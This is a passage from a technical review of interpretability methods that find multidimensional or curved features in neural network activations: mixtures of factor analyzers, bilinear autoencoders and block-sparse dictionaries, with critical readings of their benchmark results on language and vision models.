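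They also measured how much of each decomposition people can interpret, weighting each part by its length. The average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for public SAEs, on 50 activations per method. We can conclude little from the size of this gap, for two reasons. First, the scores come from different tests. For an MFA's offset, student annotators judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that distant points lacked. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each latent's published description fitted the context. Second, an MFA's centre also includes whatever all activations have in common. An SAE stores this in its offset $b$, which the score leaves out.

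MFAs have stronger results on a benchmark for locating variables, where they beat SAEs on all eight combinations of model and variable. The variables are the continent, country or language of a named place, and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A supervised procedure selects the parts of a decomposition that best match the variable, and researchers then check whether changing those parts changes the model's answer as predicted. For continents in Gemma, MFAs scored 85.7%, against 71.7% for SAEs and 84.2% for DAS, a method that learns its subspace from labelled examples. On the multiple-choice task, DAS scored about 92% for both models, while MFAs scored 80.2% on Gemma and 70.5% on Llama, where even principal components did better. Shafran and colleagues fitted the MFAs to the benchmark's own training prompts, which may have given them an advantage over SAEs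 trained on general text.

In Gemma, the centres alone were enough for the continent, country and language. Without the directions inside the regions, accuracy on the multiple-choice task fell from 80% to 39%, so the MFA stored the position of the correct option mostly within regions.

Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving the activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

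$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

The median score, which combines fluency with closeness to the intended concept, was about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma. On Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised method scored higher than both. Moving towards a centre also shrinks the rest of the activation by the factor $1 - \alpha$. Steering "lundi" towards a region for Tuesday would weaken its French component too, unless the centre also had a French component.

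### Small autoencoders

Francel's SMixAE (2026), which aims to find manifolds in language models, allows several units to contribute to one activation. Each unit is a small autoencoder, called an expert. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the encoder applies a linear map to the activation, followed by a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones. It splits the result into one part per expert and compresses each part to $b$ numbers:

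$$z_e = P_e\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(W_e x + c_e)$$

Only the experts with the longest codes $z_e$ in a batch of activations remain active. An expert-specific linear map and a shared one then expand the code. If $D_e$ is the product of the two, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{e \in S} D_e z_e$$

where $S$ is the set of active experts. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as in other autoencoders.

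A weekday expert and a French expert can both be active, so this approach can handle "lundi". But the decoder is linear, so each expert's contribution lies in a flat subspace of at most $b$ dimensions, as with a block. The experts differ from blocks in the encoder, which can compute the $b$ coordinates nonlinearly. This might help separate overlapping features, but it doesn't let an expert represent shapes that a block of the same size cannot.

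Francel had already noted that SMixAE fails on artificial sums of manifolds. Fel and colleagues improved it by removing the leaky ReLU and selecting the active experts separately for each activation, which makes it close to a block dictionary. They argue that a ReLU confines a code to nonnegative coordinates, and so to a wedge of the subspace. That argument applies only loosely to SMixAE, since a leaky ReLU followed by a linear map can produce either sign. They report the combined effect of the two changes, so the new selection rule may account for much of the improvement.

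### Latents that square the activation

A bilinear autoencoder has latents that are quadratic in the activation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, gave each latent two directions and multiplied the two projections, $z_i = (l_i \cdot x)(r_i \cdot x)$. The follow-up by Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, allows a weighted sum of such products, which has the general form

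$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x$$

with a symmetric matrix $W_i$ for each latent.

The formula $x^2 + y^2$ shows why this can help with a circle. Every point on a circle of radius one around the origin satisfies $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ span the weekday plane, a latent with $W = u_1 u_1^\top + u_2 u_2^\top$ has the value

$$z = (u_1 \cdot x)^2 + (u_2 \cdot x)^2$$

For day $k$ this is $\cos^2(2\pi k/7) + \sin^2(2\pi k/7) = 1$, so the latent has the same value on all seven days, whereas a ReLU latent that points at Monday is zero on four of them. One quadratic latent can therefore indicate that a weekday is present, but not which one. To identify the day, one has to project the activation onto $u_1$ and $u_2$.

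The autoencoder doesn't reconstruct $x$ itself but the matrix $X = xx^\top$, whose entries are the products of all pairs of entries of $x$. The reconstruction reuses the encoder's matrices:

$$\hat{X} = \sum_i z_i W_i$$

For an activation with 1,024 entries, $X$ has about a million. The training procedure avoids writing it out by expanding the squared error:

$$\|\hat{X} - X\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j \langle W_i, W_j\rangle - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + (x \cdot x)^2$$

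Here $\langle W_i, W_j \rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. It depends only on the weights, and for latents with $W_i = w_i w_i^\top$ it equals $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$.

For each latent, the sparsity penalty compares the sum of the absolute values over a batch of tokens with the root of the sum of their squares. The penalty is 0 if the latent is non-zero on only one token and 1 if it has the same value on all of them. Scaling the values doesn't change the penalty, so training can't lower it by shrinking them. The 2026 version first subtracts a learned offset from each latent.

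### Problems with reconstructing products

Since $(-x)(-x)^\top = xx^\top$, the model can't distinguish an activation from its opposite. Dooms and colleagues regard this as an advantage when a network uses both ends of a line for the same concept, because an SAE would need two latents for it. But superposition can also put different features at the two ends, as in the earlier example of $h = a_1 - a_2$, and squaring $h$ removes the sign that distinguishes them. Similarly, if the twelve months form a circle around the origin, January and July are opposite points and have the same product matrix.

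A single latent also doesn't reconstruct a circle. The latent in the $x^2 + y^2$ example adds the same matrix for every day, while $xx^\top$ changes with the day. That latent accounts for at most half of the squared Frobenius norm of $xx^\top$, and the rest requires more latents.

Sums of features cause a larger difficulty. For "lundi", the product is

$$xx^\top = m_w m_w^\top + m_f m_f^\top + m_w m_f^\top + m_f m_w^\top$$

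with $m_w$ for the weekday part and $m_f$ for the French part. The last two terms belong to the combination, not to either feature. With $n$ perpendicular features of equal length, the features' own terms account for only $1/n$ of the squared size of the matrix. An activation that is a sparse sum of features therefore doesn't generally have a sparse product matrix, unless the dictionary also has latents for pairs. Dooms and colleagues treat the sparse decomposition of $xx^\top$ as a working hypothesis and not as an established fact about networks.

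### Geometry from the weights

The eigenvectors of $W_i$ are perpendicular directions $v_j$ for which the latent splits into separate squares:

$$z_i = \sum_j \lambda_j\, (v_j \cdot x)^2$$

The weights $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues, and the latent responds only to the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues. If there are two of these, the subspace is a plane. The points in it where the latent has the same value form circles if the eigenvalues are positive and equal, ellipses if they are positive but unequal, and hyperbolas if they have opposite signs. With opposite signs, the latent is high when the direction with the positive eigenvalue is strongly present and the other is not. Researchers can read all this from the weights without running the model on any text.

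The weights don't show how the activations are distributed. The latent $x^2 + y^2$ would be the same whether the activations formed seven points, a continuous ring or a filled disc. Its circles are always centred on the origin because the formula has no linear term, but in the 2025 paper the first digits of years form an off-centre circle, and tokens for "new" form an off-centre triangle. Such shapes become visible only when the activations are projected into the subspace that the weights specify.

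### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions of $W_i$. Each combines the outer products of shared directions $w_j$ as $W_i = \sum_j C_{ij} w_j w_j^\top$, but they differ in how tightly they constrain the weights $C$.

| Regime | Limit on $C$ | Where a latent has a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | One direction per latent | Far out in either direction along one line |
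| Composite | Only 0.1% of the weights may be non-zero | Outside an ellipsoid, or on one side of a hyperboloid, in a few dimensions |
| Quadratic | None | Beyond any such surface, in any number of dimensions |

They trained all three on the even layers of the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an Alibaba language model. At each layer, the quadratic version reconstructed best, followed by the composite and then the atomic one. They take the gap between composite and quadratic as evidence that manifolds spread over many more directions than their intrinsic dimension requires. But a model with fewer restrictions should reconstruct better whatever the true shapes are, so the ordering is weak evidence for curved features.

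At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents well. Many needed only one, though some were more complicated. Nearly all the quadratic latents used many dimensions. Low-dimensional latents therefore appeared only when the training imposed them. Their low dimension is partly a consequence of the limit on $C$, though this doesn't make them wrong.

Many of the composite latents are easy to interpret. One spreads the token "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another has opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place. Dooms and colleagues also found clusters and lines, including a cone for specific years, so not all of their latents are curved features.

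They also prove that atomic latents are much more selective than SAE latents. For random unit vectors with 1,024 entries, a squared projection exceeds 0.5 about $10^{56}$ times less often than a plain projection. The gap comes from using the same threshold for both quantities, not from squaring. A squared projection above 0.5 means a projection beyond 0.71 in either direction, so an SAE latent with a threshold of 0.71 would fire half as often as the atomic one.

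Individual latents also varied between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. They agreed by 15 to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs, so quadratic latents don't seem to solve the problem of unstable dictionaries.

Dooms and colleagues have not yet shown that the model uses these shapes. They say the most fruitful next step is causal ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and measuring the effect on the output. This is harder for quadratic latents than for SAE latents. Researchers can subtract an SAE latent's contribution from the activation because it is a vector, but a quadratic latent contributes a matrix to $\hat{X}$, so they first have to decide how to change $x$.

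### The geometry each architecture assumes

Hindupur and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that an autoencoder's architecture implies an assumption about the geometry of the features. Fel and colleagues similarly call any such method a hypothesis about how the activations arose. A standard SAE assumes that a flat boundary can separate a feature from everything else, whereas a TopK SAE separates features by angle, as in the weekday plots by Bhalla and colleagues.

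Other variants change the assumption without introducing multidimensional units. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) uses matching pursuit to extract hierarchical features. Matching pursuit selects the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Suppose the directions for "math" and "algebra" have a cosine of 0.8, and an activation contains only "math" with strength 1. An ordinary encoder gives "algebra" a score of 0.8 before any offset, but matching pursuit subtracts "math" first, which leaves nothing to score. The method assumes that the best single match is a real component, so if the first choice is wrong, every later step works with the wrong remainder.

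*Priors in Time* (Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs lack an assumption about sequences. An SAE's training loss is a sum over separate activations, so shuffling a text's activations does not change it. Yet activations depend on earlier tokens, and their geometry can change along a sentence, as the shrinking weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B shows. Block dictionaries do not address this, and Fel and colleagues suspect they would suit language and video poorly for this kind of reason.

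Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, combine an SAE with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. They prove that the best possible solutions of their training objective recover certain kinds of data on a union of manifolds. In their experiments on images and language model activations, the hybrid estimated manifold dimensions accurately and gave sparser codes than comparable SAEs, with no worse reconstruction. The proof assumes a union, so it does not cover a token like "lundi" if its activation is a sum of points from several manifolds. Training may also fail to reach these best solutions.

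### What would count against a geometry

Testing predictions that follow from one geometry but not another would give better evidence of which is right than low reconstruction error or good results on artificial data. Neither of those is conclusive, because a sufficiently flexible unit fits almost anything and a method usually does well on data that follow its own assumptions.

Researchers could compare the centres of the regions in a union. If the vector from the English weekdays region to the French weekdays region is nearly the same as the vector from English months to French months, the activations behave like sums, and the MFA has learned the same French component twice. If the two vectors differ greatly, French does not make a fixed contribution, which counts against the additive model.

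Growing the dictionary also tests whether its units match the features. If they do, a larger dictionary should keep the existing units and add rarer ones. Units that keep dividing instead are tiles, each covering part of a feature. In the MFAs, adding regions made each one narrower, and larger mixtures did not consistently improve steering, as one would expect if flat regions were covering broader or curved features.

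Ablating a quadratic latent should change the outputs that depend on the feature and leave other outputs unchanged. The latent should also do better than a few linear latents that span the same subspace, since otherwise the squaring adds nothing.

Every method here could also be tested with the random-weights control that Gerasimov and colleagues applied to SAEs. If the regions, experts or quadratic latents look as orderly on an untrained network as on a trained one, their shapes come from the text or the method, not from what the network learned.

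## How well block-sparse dictionaries recover and describe activations

A block dictionary rebuilds an activation from a few active blocks, each of which can contribute any point in its own small subspace. Fel and colleagues tested three versions, mostly on vision models. Their Vanilla version has an ordinary linear encoder and keeps only the blocks with the longest codes. The Grassmannian version selects blocks the same way, but uses the same perpendicular directions within each block to encode and decode. The Group Lasso version shortens every code, which turns off weak blocks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tests a similar dictionary, SASA, on language models. SASA also keeps the blocks with the longest codes, and a penalty discourages each block from using more dimensions than it needs.

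### Sums of known manifolds

Fel and colleagues began with artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, discs, spheres, helices and similar shapes. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four features, with no noise. The features' embedding dimensions added up to about 237, so their subspaces had to overlap, unlike those in the benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues.

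To score a dictionary, they matched each feature with the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence. They decoded from that block alone and computed the $R^2$ between the result and the feature's true contribution. A TopK SAE has no blocks, so they used as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature had embedding dimensions. The upper limit came from an oracle that was given the active subspaces and estimated only the coordinates.

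| Method | Average $R^2$ per feature |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse versions | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, with regions added up | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, as changed by Fel and colleagues | 0.85 |
| SMixAE, as published | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | about 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, as published | 0.38 |

The high scores of the block-sparse versions were not guaranteed, because these dictionaries choose the active blocks in a single pass through a linear encoder, and finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable in general. But the data fit the assumptions of block sparsity, since they are sparse sums of points from small flat subspaces. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings. For the Vanilla version, these were four active blocks of four dimensions each. The number of blocks matched the true number of active features,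 which is unknown for a real network.

The SAE's average of 0.53 is hard to interpret because it covers all features and doesn't separate the effect of having several dimensions from other difficulties. The SAE's latents could take negative values in this test, so one latent is enough for a line segment. If the SAE had recovered all the segments perfectly, its average on the other shapes would have been only 0.06.

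### When an SAE runs out of active latents

Dalili and Mahdavi made 256 features, each occupying a flat subspace of between 1 and 16 dimensions, and summed four of them per data point with a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs and SASA dictionaries with 4,096 decoder directions each, and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of each feature's contribution.

With 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per feature dimension, from 2.0 latents for one-dimensional features to 31.8 for 16-dimensional ones. Michaud and colleagues found the same ratio for shells with a varying radius. The SAE explained at least 92.6% of the variance within every feature's subspace, so having several dimensions did not by itself cause the SAE to tile a feature.

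With 32 active latents, each of the four features could have only eight on average. Features of up to 12 dimensions hardly changed, but the 16-dimensional ones spread over 647 latents, and the variance explained within their subspaces fell to 47.1%. SASA covered these features with about two blocks of eight and explained 83.0%. It did worse than the SAE on one-dimensional features, explaining 91.6% against 99.6%. An active block uses eight coordinates even if the feature needs only one. The advantage of blocks in this test therefore depends on the total number of dimensions of the active features relative to the number of latents allowed to be active.

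### Scores on GPT-2 small

Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison uses layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each dictionary had 24,576 decoder directions, saw 300 million tokens of web text and used about 120 non-zero values per token. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 blocks of six, with 20 blocks active. The comparison SAEs were TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and the researchers trained each with three random seeds. They used five kinds of measure:

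- The CE score measures how well the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations. It is 100% if the prediction loss stays the same, and 0% if the loss is as high as with all the activations set to zero.
- First-letter absorption comes from the benchmark by Chanin and colleagues. Probes select a few main latents that best predict a word's first letter. Mean absorption estimates how much of the letter's representation other latents carry. Full absorption is the share of words on which all the main latents are off and another latent carries a substantial part.
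- Family absorption applies the same idea to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and animals.
- Member prediction starts from the units that best detect a family, and tests whether a linear classifier can identify the member, such as Tuesday, from their values.
- Automated interpretability is the accuracy with which a language model can predict, from a unit's automatically written label, which other texts activate the unit.

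The next table compares SASA with the best of the three SAEs on each measure.

| Measure | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| CE score (higher is better) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Family absorption, mean (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Family absorption, full (lower is better) | 25.0% | 10.9% |
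| Member prediction (higher is better) | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability (higher is better) | 88.4% | 83.2% |

SASA had a CE score of 98.7%, compared with 99.6 to 99.7% for the SAEs. It therefore left 1.3% of the possible damage to the model's predictions, three to four times the 0.3 to 0.4% left by the SAEs.

SASA's gain on first letters depends on the settings. Dalili and Mahdavi tried three dictionary sizes, each with 60, 120 and 240 active values, and SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of the nine combinations. With 24,576 directions and 60 active values, it did worse than BatchTopK, scoring 10.7% against 9.1%. SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine combinations, but that measure counts a latent as off only if its value is practically zero. All six coordinates of an active SASA block are almost always non-zero, so a coordinate can avoid counting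 as off while representing little of the letter.

On concept families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine combinations, although in one the gap was only half a percentage point. Here a whole block counts as one unit, while each SAE latent counts separately, and a block with six directions has more room for a family than a latent with one. With blocks of two directions instead of six, SASA's family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate. This fits the idea that families need several dimensions, but larger units might score better regardless of the geometry.

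Member prediction is fairer in one respect, since every method may use at most six decoder directions. But a unit is eligible only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. This usually excludes the latents that identify single days in a shattered representation, such as one that fires only on "Monday". The test therefore measures whether units that detect the family also identify the member, and an SAE can do badly even if its full code identifies every member perfectly. When Dalili and Mahdavi allowed 24 directions, the gap halved, with SASA at 94.8% and BatchTopK at 86.7%.

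SASA's lower interpretability score could mean that its blocks are harder to describe. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one short description may not fit a block that combines several related values. The score also treats the length of a block's contribution as its activity, so it rewards descriptions for predicting when the block fires but not for explaining what the position inside it means, which is the information blocks are meant to add.

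### An unmatched comparison on Mistral 7B

For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues published. SASA reduced mean first-letter absorption from 66.1% to 25.9% and full absorption from 17.0% to 4.4%. It also had a slightly higher CE score, 95.1% against 94.1%.

The two dictionaries differ in more than their use of blocks. The SAE had 65,536 latents, with about 285 active, and was trained on a billion tokens. SASA had 32,768 directions in blocks of eight, with ten blocks active, and was trained on half as many tokens. On GPT-2, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% as the number of active latents grew from 60 to 240, so much of the gap on Mistral could come from the SAE having more active latents.

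### Group 1473

To find a SASA block for time in GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi ranked the blocks by how well the length of their codes separated time words from other words. The best one, Group 1473, responds to days, months, years and seasons in ordinary text. The four categories occupy distinct regions in a plot of the codes' first two principal components. The five contexts with the strongest activations all contain a weekday.

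Another plot shows the months around a circle in calendar order, but it is weak evidence. Dalili and Mahdavi made it by fitting a linear map from the block's six coordinates to evenly spaced points on a circle. With only twelve monthly averages to fit, such a map would explain about half of the variance in the target positions even if the codes were random.

Engels and colleagues found separate clusters of latents for days, months and years at the same layer of GPT-2 small. SASA put all three in one block, together with the seasons. If the days lie in a plane inside the block and the other categories lie outside it, the block contains a mixture, which is reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition. Other SASA blocks look more like topics than single features. One in GPT-2 has separate clusters for sports, championships and awards, and one in Mistral 7B has cities and countries in different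 regions.

Block sparsity doesn't discourage merging separate features into one block. If two features never occur together, merging them doesn't increase the number of active blocks, and it frees a block for something else. If two independent features often occur together, merging them reduces that number. The separability and mixture indices could detect both cases, but neither Dalili and Mahdavi nor Fel and colleagues report applying them to learned blocks. A learned block may therefore contain several features instead of one irreducible feature.

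The months in Mistral 7B are a better example of a known shape inside one block. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the units that respond to month names and coloured each point on the known ring of months by the unit that contributed most there. Twelve SAE latents covered the ring, compared with two SASA blocks. The two blocks made up 67% of the activity of the selected SASA blocks, and the twelve latents made up 28% of the activity of the selected SAE latents. In the more important of the two blocks, the month averages form a complete ring in calendar order.

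### The cost of naming the active units

Reconstruction error can't settle which dictionary is better, because Fel and colleagues found that it improves with more blocks, more active blocks and larger blocks. They therefore also measured description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a permitted error. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, it has four parts:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N} L_{\text{dictionary}}$$

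The first part, the support cost, specifies which blocks are active. The second encodes their coordinates, and the third encodes corrections for any reconstruction error above the permitted level. The last encodes the dictionary, and its length is shared among the $N$ activations that use it.

SASA's settings on GPT-2 show how the support cost favours blocks. Naming 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while naming 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,089. Both dictionaries then have to transmit 120 coordinates, so the block code starts with a saving of about 910 bits, or 1.2 bits for each of the 768 entries in a GPT-2 activation. In the residual term, doubling the leftover variance in one direction costs half a bit. The blocks could therefore leave about five times as much variance in every direction before they lost the advantage. (This assumes that the leftover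 variance is well above the permitted error in all directions.)

The saving also depends on how the active latents are encoded. The formula treats every set of $k$ units as equally likely, but real latents differ in frequency and often fire in related groups. If an SAE's latents always fired in fixed groups of six, a good code could specify the groups and use no more bits than the block dictionary. In principle, the couplings that Bhalla and colleagues fitted between latents could provide such a code. Part of the 910-bit saving therefore comes from an inefficient code for the SAE rather than from the geometry of the features.

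### Description length on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues calculated description lengths for DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that produces one activation for each patch of an image. To choose the permitted error, they rounded the model's activations more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the $R^2$ between rounded and original activations fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They used 20% error for the main result and also tested 1%, 5% and 10%.

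The comparison used 96 dictionaries of each version, trained on the final layer, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active, and block sizes from 1 to 32. At 20% error, Grassmannian dictionaries with larger blocks had shorter descriptions than those with one-dimensional blocks, for every number of total and active blocks. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

The baseline in this comparison is weak. A Grassmannian dictionary with blocks of size one is an SAE that, unlike most SAEs, must use the same directions for encoding and decoding. It also has only as many directions as the block dictionary has blocks, so a dictionary with blocks of four has four times as many directions and active coordinates. The formula penalizes these extras, but a fairer test would compare the best SAE of any size with the best block dictionary of any size.

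With blocks of size one, the Vanilla version is a more ordinary SAE. Its best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as blocks. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and the grid of block sizes is coarse, so they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular value.

### How many dimensions a block occupies

A block with 16 dimensions may use only some of them. To measure this on DINOv3, Fel and colleagues used the stable rank, which is roughly the total variance of a block's codes divided by the variance along their strongest direction. It is 1 if the codes lie on a line and 16 if they spread evenly over 16 dimensions. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even in 16-dimensional blocks. In a blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*,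 Fel, Kowal and Byun report this average over 32,000 concepts and conclude that most concepts in vision models appear to have two to four dimensions.

Fel and colleagues also computed the effective rank, which is based on the entropy of the variance across directions and gives more weight to weak directions than the stable rank does. In Vanilla and Grassmannian dictionaries with blocks of 16, it was 60 to 66% of the block size, or about ten dimensions. The same block can have a low stable rank and a much higher effective rank. For example, if one direction has a variance of 1 and fifteen others have 2/15 each, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is more than 11. The blocks seem to have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Only the Group Lasso version also had an effective rank of about three.

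The weak directions might belong to the feature, or they might pick up noise and parts of other features. Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments on artificial data show that a block's rank can greatly overstate a feature's dimension. They trained SASA with blocks of ten on features of one to eight dimensions. The blocks for one-dimensional features had an average rank of 7.1 without the penalty on dimensions and 4.2 with it. The blocks for eight-dimensional features had ranks of about 8 either way. These are ranks of a block's encoder and decoder weights, not its codes, so they are not directly comparable with the DINOv3 figures. Training the same dictionaries on artificial data with only one-dimensional features would show how high the stable rank goes for such features.

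### Classes, light and shadow

Fel and colleagues tested whether blocks correspond to recognisable concepts, using the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet image dataset. For each class, they found the block that best detected it and scored its detection with F1, which combines the share of class images that the block finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Blocks scored higher than single latents at every sparsity level, and the gap grew with block size.

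This test also gives larger blocks more freedom. For each pair of class and block, Fel and colleagues used the class labels to fit a direction inside the block and measured the code along it. An SAE latent has only one direction, leaving only a threshold to fit. The result shows that a block's subspace often contains a good direction for a class, but not that the whole block responds to that class or that one could find the direction without labels.

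With 64 units active, maps of where a concept is active in an image were also about five times smoother with blocks of four than with single latents. This would be expected if the same block stays active as an object's appearance changes, while different SAE latents turn on and off. But a block that merges several neighbouring concepts would also give a smoother map.

To study lighting as a physical variable, they rendered twelve 3D models, including a bunny and a teapot, while moving a simulated sun around and above them. They ranked DINOv3 blocks by how closely their contributions followed the lighting across all twelve models. One block tracked the amount of light that reached the object, and another tracked the volume of the shadow it cast. Both blocks fired on every model, so neither depends on a particular object. The length of the light block's code followed the true brightness at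 every height of the sun.

This is good evidence that DINOv3 represents lighting separately from objects, but weaker evidence for multidimensional blocks. Fel and colleagues chose the two blocks because they followed the lighting, so the close match is partly a result of the selection. Code length is also a single number, so one SAE latent could in principle follow brightness just as well. They say that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, but they don't report running one on these renderings.

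### One block for curves

Block-sparse dictionaries can be tested on InceptionV1's curve features, which researchers already knew about. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues found neurons in the model's early layers that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. In 2024, Gorton used an SAE to find latents for orientations that no neuron covered. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that stays active for curves of every orientation and represents them as one connected loop.

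Fel and colleagues analysed the loop by rotating an artificial curve through 360 degrees and splitting the block's response into harmonics. The first harmonic goes around a circle once per full rotation, the second twice and the third three times. These three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Turning the curve by 180 degrees leaves the second harmonic unchanged, which they use to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

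Any periodic response can be written as a sum of harmonics, so they tested whether the higher ones came from noise. They kept the first harmonic of the input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal size, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then each held only 0.04% of the variance, which rules out noise as the source of the original higher harmonics.

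The harmonics in the network's response to curves could come simply from neurons that respond to narrow ranges of orientation. Suppose a layer had many identical neurons with evenly spaced preferred orientations and bell-shaped (von Mises) responses about 48 degrees wide at half their height. The first four harmonics of the layer's response would then hold about 45%, 30%, 16% and 6% of the variance. In the actual network they held 43.6%, 25.9%, 16.8% and 7.4%. Ordinary narrow tuning would therefore produce nearly the same harmonics that Fel and colleagues, in their blog post, call symmetries the model has learned. One block still holds the whole range of orientations that neurons and SAE latents divide among themselves, so the main result stands.

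### Blocks that split or mix concepts

A block may fail to learn a whole feature even when it is large enough to hold it. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied this problem for the Grassmannian version in *A deeper analysis of block-sparse featurizers* (2026). Chang and Krutsylo report in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) that the study found artificial features can still split across blocks, and that some pairs of blocks capture complementary parts of the same feature. These results qualify the high recovery scores that Fel and colleagues reported, which are averages at the best settings.

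Dalili and Mahdavi's redundancy check would not detect complementary pairs, meaning two blocks that hold perpendicular halves of one feature. They took the 500 most active blocks of a SASA dictionary for GPT-2 and measured, for each pair of blocks, the largest cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The median was 0.13, and only 0.16% of pairs were above 0.5. Few of these blocks therefore duplicate each other, but a complementary pair would have a cosine of zero.

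Chang and Krutsylo used object labels to keep concepts together. They trained Vanilla block dictionaries on the final layer of DINOv3, with images of annotated objects. They initialized some blocks with the main directions of the activations on one object category. Two added training terms rewarded a block for reconstructing the difference between an object and its surroundings, and for firing on the object.

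They first compared dictionaries with 75 blocks, one for each object category, over seven training runs. For each block, they took the six image patches with the strongest responses and had GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether fixed pairs of them shared a specific meaning, such as the same part or material. Guided blocks scored 93.4%, compared with 59.9% for Vanilla blocks and 83.4% for SLiCS, an earlier method that learns a group of directions for each label. A second AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave lower scores but also ranked the guided blocks first.

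The low score for ordinary blocks may be weak evidence about the dictionaries of Fel and colleagues, which had at least 4,096 blocks for the same layer. With only 75 blocks, a dictionary can hardly avoid mixing unrelated concepts in the same block. Chang and Krutsylo made a comparison closer to normal use, with 4,096 blocks of 12 dimensions. They measured how much of the difference between an object and its surroundings a single block reconstructed. The average was 21.4% for ordinary blocks and 42.8% for guided ones, but the guided dictionary explained less of the total variance, 76.9% against 80.4%.

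Even with guidance, more than half of the difference lay outside the selected block. The blocks may still capture features, because an object category probably isn't a single feature. The difference between a dog and a lawn includes fur, ears, shape and lighting, and a dictionary that gave each of these its own block would score low on this measure.

Guidance also helped somewhat with categories whose labels it did not use. In separate runs with 75 blocks, Chang and Krutsylo left about half of the categories out of the guidance, then used separate labelled images to pick the best block for each omitted category. These blocks detected 66.1% of the images that contained the object, compared with 57.2% for Vanilla blocks, with false alarms on about 5% of the other images in both cases. A Vanilla dictionary with the added training terms but without the special starting directions detected 59.2%.

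### Models, layers and independent checks

These tests cover few models and layers. The language results come from one layer each of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and only the GPT-2 comparison matches the dictionaries in size, training data and sparsity. The description lengths and the number of occupied dimensions come from the final layer of the mid-sized DINOv3 model. Fel and colleagues don't report how much their recovery scores vary across training seeds. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated the matched GPT-2 runs with three seeds, but they compared average scores and did not check whether the same blocks reappeared. SAEs often learn different directions in a shared subspace from run to run, so stable blocks would be one of the clearest benefits of the approach.

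Many of the same people worked on the theory and its main tests. Bhalla and colleagues proposed the additive mixture of manifolds, Fel and colleagues generated their artificial data from that model, and several researchers worked on both papers. Dalili and Mahdavi separately developed a very similar architecture and tested it on language, and their results are the best independent support for blocks so far. Chang and Krutsylo also work separately, and their results with ordinary Vanilla dictionaries, a partial outside check on vision, are less favourable.

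SASA's results don't settle the doubt that Fel and colleagues raised about using blocks on language, which concerns structure that develops across a sequence, such as the shrinking weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B. SASA's blocks did better on weekdays, colours and other families that a single token can name, and all of its scores treat tokens separately. A direct test would follow one block along a sentence and check whether its code still identifies the day as the ring shrinks, or whether other blocks encode the day instead.

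## Changing a model's behaviour by moving inside a recovered subspace

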